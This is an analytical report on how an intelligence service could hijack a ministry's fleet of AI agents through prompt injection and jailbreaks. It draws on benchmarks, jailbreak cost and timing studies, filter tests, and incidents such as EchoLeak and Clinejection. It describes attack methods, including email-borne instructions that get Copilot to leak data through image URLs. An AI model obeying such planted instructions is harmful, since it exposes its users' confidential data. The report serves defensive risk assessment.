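A repeat rate of 50% is about a hundred times the overall success rate against Opus 4.5, which is 0.5%. If every text had the same small chance against Opus, about one repeat in 200 would have worked. Success therefore depends far more on the text than on luck, and copies that receive the same input will tend to have the same outcome, though not always. An average of 50% could mean that half the texts always work, or that each text works half the time. In the second case, one mailing would subvert about 25 of the ministry's 50 copies.

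Models other than the attacked one may have caused some of the failures. In some scenarios a second language model simulated the replies from the agent's tools, and in most scenarios a model judged whether the final answer hid the attack. Either of these models could respond differently on a second run.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested jailbreaks by collecting ten responses to every prompt and having another model score each from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to somebody with harmful aims. They call the average of the ten scores a jailbreak's strength and use the highest score to determine its success. For a fleet of identical copies, strength is roughly the share that an attack would subvert, while success is closer to whether it would subvert at least one of ten copies. A weak jailbreak can therefore be enough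 for an attacker who needs only one copy, but not for one who wants the whole fleet.

Turning off the random choice of words should make copies behave more alike. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, did this as far as the software allowed and ran a sample of 120 attacks three times. The overall success rate varied by less than three percentage points. Individual attacks could still have worked in one run and failed in another, because such changes can cancel out in the overall rate. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4's answers varied even with this setting.

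### Changing the page, the instructions or the filter

Copies of a model in a real fleet rarely see the same attack in the same surroundings. TRAP, a benchmark built by Korgul's team, is useful here because it changes one part of an attack at a time. The team used replicas of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, from an existing test environment called REAL. They gave web-browsing agents 18 ordinary tasks on these sites, such as finding the details of a calendar event. They planted 35 different texts in each task, one at a time, for a total of 630 attacks per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The average success rate across six models was 25%.

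Small changes to an attack greatly affected how often it succeeded. On the copy of Gmail, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked a planted button in 46% of trials but a planted link in only 6%, with the rest of the attack kept the same. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66% and 9%. On the copy of LinkedIn, text planted in a person's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time against three openly available models, compared with 4% for text in a random post. When the user told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rates were 59% and 1%.

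An attacker who knows the agent's task can succeed more often. Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the attack's wording to mention the user's task, for example by replacing "the content" with "the event details". On one calendar task, this raised the number of successes across all six models from 7 to 39 out of 210. On a food delivery task, it rose from 14 to 35, although the attack worked slightly less often against DeepSeek-R1. The samples are small, but they suggest that a service would benefit from writing a separate version for each job in the ministry, which would still take much less work than cultivating each official.

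The texts in TRAP also used Cialdini's principles of influence, most of which Burkett recommends to case officers. Appeals to what others do (social proof) worked in nearly a third of attempts, and appeals to a shared identity in fewer than a fifth. Models had different weaknesses. Successful attacks on GPT-5 relied most on social proof and consistency, while those on DeepSeek-R1 relied most on authority. Knowing which appeal works on a model is useful against every copy of it, unlike what a case officer learns about one official.

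Copies in a fleet can also differ in whether they reason at length before acting. Anthropic attacked its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Against Claude Sonnet 5 in coding work, a new and stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19% of attempts with reasoning on and 40% with it off. Against Claude Opus 5, the success rate was slightly higher with reasoning on (91%) than off (85%). So in a fleet with mixed settings, copies with identical weights would have quite different chances of being compromised.

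Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. The safer reading is that the same model faced attacks suited to each setting, although VentureBeat describes them as the same attack.

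There is much less evidence on changing only the standing instructions, the most obvious way a ministry's copies would differ. Anthropic tested the same model with no standing instructions and with those for its public chat site. The instructions improved how the model dealt with harmful requests overall, but made no clear difference in long conversations about elections, where 90% of responses were appropriate without them and 88% with them. Both comparisons involve users who ask for something harmful, so the result might not hold for instructions hidden in an email.

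Filters have had more testing. Anthropic's filter inspects what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. The table shows how the stronger version of Shade did with and without the filter, given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

| Model, with reasoning on | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios with a success, no filter | Scenarios with a success, with filter |
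|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The filter stopped most attempts on three of the four models, but Shade still succeeded at least once in almost every scenario. It had trained on those same 40 scenarios, an advantage that Anthropic thinks few real attackers would have. Such a filter makes an attacker fail more often before succeeding, which helps a ministry only if someone monitors the failed attempts.

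Anthropic got better results in web-browsing tests by combining a filter on the model's input with a second one that blocks dangerous actions. Without filters, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with both filters none did. The attackers had developed their attack texts against an older model, so the result doesn't show what they could do after studying the filters.

### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

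Developers have begun to publish how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks, taken from Gray Swan's competitions, that had worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

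These models have improved a lot on their predecessors. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in an older Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If each of those attempts had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would have succeeded 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99% of the time. The actual success rate at a hundred attempts was lower, which means that some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times in one of the hard situations should expect to keep failing. For a ministry, this suggests that copies survive a first wave of attacks partly because their situations are harder to attack.

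The low figures for the newest models come from attacks written for other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors did not attack, because attacks work better against the model they were written for. An intelligence service that had spent months on Fable itself would have better attacks than the ones that produced the 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The figures also depend on which attacks and scenarios are in the test. Anthropic gave Opus 5's failure rate within fifteen attempts as 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios were added. In July the same test put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 43.9%, so models with closely related names can differ by a factor of two.

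### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack's chance of working on other models depends heavily on which model it first beat. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% across the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

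Forty-four attacks are a small sample, and they may have been more alike because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. But the 2025 competition showed the same pattern with more people and more models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to share weaknesses. A ministry may therefore get less protection from upgrading to a newer model from the same developer than from switching to another developer.

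TRAP seems to confirm that attacks that work on more robust models tend to work on less robust ones too. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust of the six models tested, an average of 82.5% also worked on each of the others. Of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least robust, an average of 39.1% also worked on each of the others, and only 26% worked on GPT-5.

But in TRAP this contrast comes mostly from the difference in how often the two models failed. Korgul and colleagues tried the same 630 attacks on all six models and counted how often the same attack worked on two of them. 80 attacks worked on GPT-5, 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures and 26% of DeepSeek's. Even if every attack that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek, the second figure would have been only 29%. So TRAP shows that DeepSeek shared almost all of GPT-5's weaknesses,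 but not that attackers who start from a weak model learn little about a strong one. The competition is better evidence on that question, because its participants wrote attacks for particular models.

### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

Before answering, a model turns each text into long lists of numbers called internal representations. Angell and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these representations, and that models with similar representations would therefore be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They tested 20 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests.

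To measure how similar two models were, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each one, found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if these sets overlapped. The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. It predicted success well for every pair of very similar models. Results varied for dissimilar pairs, some of which still shared jailbreaks. The link was stronger among larger models.

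To test whether similarity causes transfer or only correlates with it, the team also made one model more like another by training it on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The imitation's representations moved closer to the original's, and jailbreaks developed on the imitation then worked better on the original. This would matter to an intelligence service that can't get hold of the ministry's model but can ask the commercial version ordinary questions, none of which would look like an attack.

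Copies of one model represent the same text identically, so they are at the most similar end of this scale. The study didn't test copies, but its results give no reason to expect that copies given the same inputs would differ in which jailbreaks they resist.

Some attacks hardly transfer between models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change the input, such as the words of an email, from attacks that change a model's internal numbers directly. For example, suppose a network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w to get its output, w · φ(x). A second network stores a rotated version of the list, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation matrix, and has weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input that fools one will fool the other.

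If an attacker instead adds a small change δ to the internal numbers, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if the rotation lines up with the weights. For a random rotation of a list of H numbers, typically about √(2/(πH)) of the harm carries over, which is a little over 1% when H is 4,096.

Real networks behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. Altered pictures that fooled one classifier often fooled the others, but this was rarely true of changes to a classifier's internal numbers. They also jailbroke language models by feeding in strings of numbers in place of words, and these strings almost never worked on a different model. In a test on 16 models that can read both text and pictures, text attacks tuned on two models had success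 rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14.

Earlier researchers were puzzled that pictures designed to jailbreak one image-reading model failed on others. Gupta's team explains that these models convert a picture into something like a change in their internal numbers, so a jailbreak picture works on a second model only if the two models' internal numbers are closely aligned.

The internal numbers of two copies with the same weights are perfectly aligned, so in the example Q does nothing and all of the harm carries over. An outsider can't change the internal numbers of a ministry's model directly, but he can attach a picture to an email that the model reads. A picture tuned to that model might work on every copy of it, even if it is useless against another supplier's model. Making such a picture normally requires the model's weights, so this is mainly a worry for organisations that run models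 anyone can download.

### What a second model adds to a fleet

The obvious defence is to use more than one model. Decades ago, engineers had a similar idea for software that must not fail. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. This works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they are, by running 27 programs on a million test cases each. Students at two universities had written the programs to one specification. The programs were mostly very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

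TRAP's results allow the same test of language models. Of its 630 attacks, 80 succeeded against GPT-5 and 128 against Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the two models' failures were independent, about 16 attacks would have succeeded against both, but 72 did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already warned of correlated failures across different AI systems, based on the 2025 competition.

The next table uses the transfer rates that Korgul and colleagues published to calculate the results for a fleet that is half GPT-5 and half another model. The figures apply if an attacker picks one of TRAP's attacks at random and all copies of a model respond alike.

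| Fleet | Whole fleet falls | Whole fleet would fall if failures were independent | At least half the fleet falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 only | 12.7% | – | 12.7% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 3.9% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 11.3% | 5.5% | 44.8% |

Adding a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1, hardly reduced the chance of losing every copy and greatly raised the chance of losing half. That would help an intelligence service that needs only one source in the ministry. These numbers probably understate the benefit of mixing models, because TRAP's texts were general-purpose. A second model should help more against attacks tuned to a single model, as the failure of Qwen's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 suggests.

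Anthropic's Fable 5.1 provides a more recent test because it is in effect a small mixed fleet. When a filter detects a request that might involve hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding tests with the stronger version of Shade, this safeguard sent about 64% of requests to the older model, and every successful attack came through that model. Anthropic counted 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and none of those attacks worked.

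The web-browsing tests gave a similar result. Opus 4.8, the older model, handled 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. About one attempt in six succeeded on it, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on Fable 5.1. The attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, however, succeeded on either model in fewer than one run in a thousand. One likely reason for the difference is that the browsing attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8, and that Shade's first version had also trained on earlier Claude models.

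Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends blocked requests to older models, but its filters block about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than before. Fewer hostile texts should therefore reach Opus 4.8.

On a platform such as GenAI.mil, which now offers ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini, the benefit of using different models depends on what each can access. If they can all open the same mailbox, an attacker needs to beat only the weakest model. Giving each model its own documents and permissions means that an attack on one exposes only what that model can reach, so variety limits the damage even when failures are correlated. A ministry that mixes models should therefore choose ones about equally hard to attack and keep their access separate.

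## Tests of the time and money needed to find a jailbreak

An intelligence service has to find a text that works before it can try it on 50 copies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has estimated the cost of this search in dollars, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, has timed its own experts doing it. Both measured jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, so their results apply only partly to an outsider who wants to hijack a ministry's AI agents.

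### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceX's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI started from 67 techniques, most of which it had adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques wrap a forbidden request in a story or document, and others claim false authority or disguise the wording.

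These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their flaws) put together another 500 by hand.

To count as universal, a combination had to get useful answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The team had 72 requests for each area. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per area. Combinations that worked on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these were tried on all 72.

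| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model. The expert's combinations did best in the same areas as the random ones, so skill mostly made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that a random search would also have found.

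Software graded the answers. People checked 600 of them and found that the software had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably somewhat higher.

Even the two weaker models were well defended in one area, biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either model, and none of the expert's combinations worked as one on Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested.

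### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing its spending on random search against Grok by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. The total for Gemini was about $5,000. The launch post gives a lower figure, $24, for Grok in hacking.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries combinations one at a time in random order. He tests each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. He then tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, which is enough to be fairly sure that a combination clears the 75% mark. In simplified notation, the formula is:

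cost = c × (8 + 95s) × n × r

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the share of combinations that survive the first eight requests, n is the average number of combinations he has to try for each one that works, and r is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose a query costs 10 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first test, and one in 50 works. Testing a combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, and testing 50 costs $87.50. If most of the working combinations are variations on one idea, they are harder to find than the same number of unrelated ones. Setting r to 2 to account for this raises the estimate to $175.

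Outside biology, this method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. When the rules of the first test were changed, the typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper to break.

For a model that nobody broke, FAR.AI could only calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every thousand would work, because otherwise at least one of the 1,000 would very probably have succeeded. An attacker would then have to try more than about 330 combinations on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200.

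The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on the two weaker models, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. The bound also depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten times as many failures would have raised it about tenfold, even if the models were no stronger.

### Wages, toolkits and attacks that adapt

These prices cover only queries, at the rates developers charge their customers. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and exclude the wages of the people who built it. The report credits 11 technical contributors, and one week's pay for them would probably exceed the roughly $8,700 that random search on Grok and Gemini cost. An intelligence service would have to build its own toolkit, though the launch post says anyone could find some of the successful building blocks with about 15 minutes of searching online.

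FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to their target by trial and error. Such attacks can work much better on strong models, but each needs its own long search. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack on the filters around AI models. The attack learned from each attempt only whether the filter had blocked it. It beat Anthropic's filter after about 660,000 queries costing $330, and the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries costing $210. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filter and had fully succeeded only once.

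Those filters protected older models, and both companies have since added countermeasures. Still, $330 is so far below $14,200 that FAR.AI's bound shouldn't be read as the minimum an attacker who adapts would have to spend.

The queries were also the cheapest part of the work. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to about $195,000 a year. At that top salary, two months of one researcher's time would cost about a hundred times as much as the queries.

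### How long the British experts needed

Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, compares models by how long his team takes to break them. In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called this "a pretty rough metric". His main example, which also appears in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), is two models released six months apart. The team took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The team had broken every system it had tested.

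The two times behind this roughly 40-fold rise are for different tasks. The team used an attack that was already public on the first model, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it, whereas the team had to invent its own attack for the second. But Davies also said that attackers improve whenever defenders do, so his team might have needed more than seven hours with the skills it had six months earlier. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

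The time the team needed to find a jailbreak also varied widely among recent models. A jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 minutes to find on one company's model and about five hours on another's. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request took about 10 minutes. The team jailbroke a model with downloadable weights in 20 minutes.

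In one of Gray Swan's competitions, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate spending on filters and training. A ministry therefore can't assume that the most capable model available is also the hardest to subvert.

Seven hours of work at the institute's top salary costs roughly $760 in wages, not counting the two years the team had spent learning to do this work well.

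### Results for models released in 2026

The institute has continued to jailbreak new models. The New York Times describes four of the institute's experts trying to get an unnamed chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe.

In spring 2026 the team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 around the start of July and found no universal jailbreak. The updates may explain part of the difference, but FAR.AI also used a much easier test.

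One of the two models that FAR.AI did not break belongs to the GPT-5.6 family. Yet OpenAI reports that the institute found universal hacking jailbreaks for this family in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an AI agent, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but the institute expects that more testing would reveal similar ones.

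The testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what its filters had flagged. A foreign intelligence service would have none of this unless it had recruited someone at OpenAI.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. That would cost more than $700,000 even at a dollar an hour. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute's experts got better results within hours, which suggests that skill and inside knowledge can help more than a great deal of computing power.

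Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a hacking jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow rather than universal, and added a filter that blocks it in more than 99% of tests, F5's *Adversarial Tales* reports. FAR.AI got its clean result about two weeks after the model returned on 1 July, but it was searching for universal jailbreaks. It would not have counted a narrow one, which might be enough for an intelligence service that wants only one thing from the model.

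The newest models are probably harder to break. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak that works reliably. The AI Security Institute's list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no newer timings.

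### From forbidden answers to hijacked agents

An intelligence service that wants a ministry's emails needs an AI agent to obey a stranger and do something ordinary, such as forwarding a message. Some of developers' strongest safeguards target weapons and hacking, and forwarding an email would trigger few of them. The institute's team needed far less time to find jailbreaks for requests outside biology, so FAR.AI's prices could overstate what a jailbreak for espionage would cost.

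Other differences make the outsider's job harder. FAR.AI attacked as a customer, who sees every answer and can send a follow-up. Some techniques in its collection also rewrite the model's standing instructions or invent earlier parts of the conversation. Someone who can only send an email can't do any of this directly. An agent may also have training and filters that help it ignore instructions hidden in documents. FAR.AI didn't test these defences, because it sent its attacks straight to the models rather than to AI agents.

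Some evidence suggests that models that are easy to jailbreak are also easy to hijack. In the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, and FAR.AI likewise found Google's model much weaker against jailbreaks than Anthropic's. But the competition used older models than FAR.AI did, and two companies are too few to show a general pattern.

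An attack on an agent also has to keep working for the whole task. OpenAI says serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and expects the attacker's costs to rise steeply if each turn needs a separate jailbreak. If every step needed its own jailbreak, and each worked 90% of the time, only 12% of 20-step tasks would finish. The institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show that one attack can sometimes work throughout a long task. Forwarding an email takes only a few steps, so a less reliable attack might be enough.

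FAR.AI's 75% threshold measures how many different requests a jailbreak works on, not how many of a ministry's 50 copies would fall.

### Practising on the public version

Attackers usually fail many times before they find a jailbreak that works. The institute's automated attack needed at least 660,000 queries and a response to each. Nobody could send a ministry 660,000 emails unnoticed, and an outsider would see no responses from a model on a closed network. An intelligence service would have to search for a jailbreak elsewhere and send the ministry only the finished text.

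The obvious place to test an attack is the public version of the same model. For example, anyone with an account can use commercial versions of the models on GenAI.mil. An intelligence service could build its own imitation of a ministry's email assistant, fill the inbox with invented messages and see everything the agent did in response to each attempt, as the participants in the prompt injection competition could.

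However, the developer might notice the attack. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly set off its monitoring and can ban them. The institute ran its automated attack on accounts exempt from bans. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries. If a developer closed each account after 100 blocked attempts, an attack of 660,000 queries could use up as many as 6,600 accounts. A state could probably get that many, but opening them would take work and might attract attention.

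Attackers can practice on models with downloadable weights without the developer seeing. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) points out that attackers can use these models to perfect their techniques before trying them on better-protected systems. If a ministry runs such a model on its own computers, the service can download the same weights. If the ministry uses a closed model, an attack developed on an open model must also work on the closed one.

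Even practice on the right model can give misleading results. The ministry may have added its own filters, or kept an older version after the public moved to a newer one. Its version may also have looser safeguards than the public one. OpenAI, for example, lets vetted security teams use its models for some hacking-related work that it blocks for others. An attack that beats the stricter public version might work better on the ministry's copies, but the service wouldn't know until it tried.

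Finding a jailbreak for a weakly defended model such as Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost a state very little, at most a few thousand dollars in queries plus the labour of assembling a toolkit from mostly public parts. The cost for the best-defended models is unknown and could be large. The institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 in hours, but they had inside access, and the institute's automated attack on older filters took months to develop. Five specialists on the institute's top salary would cost about $1 million a year. A large intelligence service could afford that, but after a year it might still have no jailbreak that worked on a ministry's own version of the newest models.

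## Incidents in deployed AI systems

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider's text can subvert AI agents in commercial use, but there are few public cases of criminals or spies doing it. The best-documented cases differ mainly in how the attacker's text or code entered the system, which also determined how many copies the attack could reach.

### One email for each mailbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak those emails and files by sending a single email. This flaw, EchoLeak, closely resembles the imagined attack on a ministry, because the attacker needed no account and no help from an insider.

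*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker sends an employee what looks like an ordinary business email but contains instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections misses them. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. Copilot then follows the instructions, looks for sensitive information and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker. The employee sees at most a broken image.

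More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the same text could have reached many copies. But each email went to one employee's mailbox, and the copy it subverted could read only what that employee could read. To target a whole ministry, an attacker would have had to email everyone in it and wait for each person to ask Copilot a suitable question.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in that the product was real, but the only known attacks were tests by the researchers who found the flaw.

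Researchers later found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Their attack worked every time they tried it under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the stolen data left from the AI service's servers rather than the user's computer. The victim's employer might therefore find no trace of the theft in its own logs.

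### One software update for every user

An attacker can give a model harmful instructions by changing the software around it. Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to their code editors. On 13 July 2025, an intruder added hidden instructions to its code to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon included them in a new release four days later, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. The intruder had obtained an access token with wider permissions than it should have had, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

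The instructions reached every programmer who installed that version, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. The hacker told the news site 404 Media that the attack was a warning and "designed to be defective", SC Media reported. That may be true, or the hacker may have been covering for a mistake. Outside researchers noticed the tampering six days after the release. Amazon then withdrew the version and issued a clean one within about a day, but it said nothing publicly until 404 Media published the story, according to CyberInsider.

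In February 2026 a prompt injection seems to have led to an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool with five million installations by its developers' count. In December 2025 the developers had set up an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on Cline's project page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, showed that instructions in the title of a report could make this agent run an outsider's program. An attacker could then steal the tokens that the developers used to publish new versions.

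The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January and tried three more times to get a proper answer. Cline fixed it on 9 February, the day the researcher went public, but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. About 4,000 downloads followed, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline replaced the release after eight hours. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that the rest of the package was unchanged and that the attack did not affect the extensions most programmers would use inside their editors.

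The intruder therefore needed to subvert only one AI agent to reach thousands of computers. Ordinary software distribution delivered an unwanted program to them along with Cline, but the copies of Cline themselves were not subverted.

It isn't certain that the intruder got the token through the injection. The researcher found signs of tampering in Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February, and thought the bug-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm it. The AI Incident Database also says only that the intruder "reportedly" used the agent.

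### Instructions on public web pages

A prompt injection on a popular web page could reach every AI agent that visits the page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for phrases typical of prompt injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 sites.

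Few of the injections would interest a spy. About four-fifths of the injections had been planted by the sites' own operators. Many were meant to stop AI companies from copying the page or to make a model that read it produce nonsense. The researchers then added injections from two other search services, which brought the total to more than 15,000. Only 13 of these tried to steal information.

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising and experiments in its own scan of the public web. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. That may be changing, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

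People already reuse prompt injections heavily. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found, and one template appeared on more than 1,000 sites. Most of these injections are crude, however. When the team asked 13 models to summarise pages containing them, even the small models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time.

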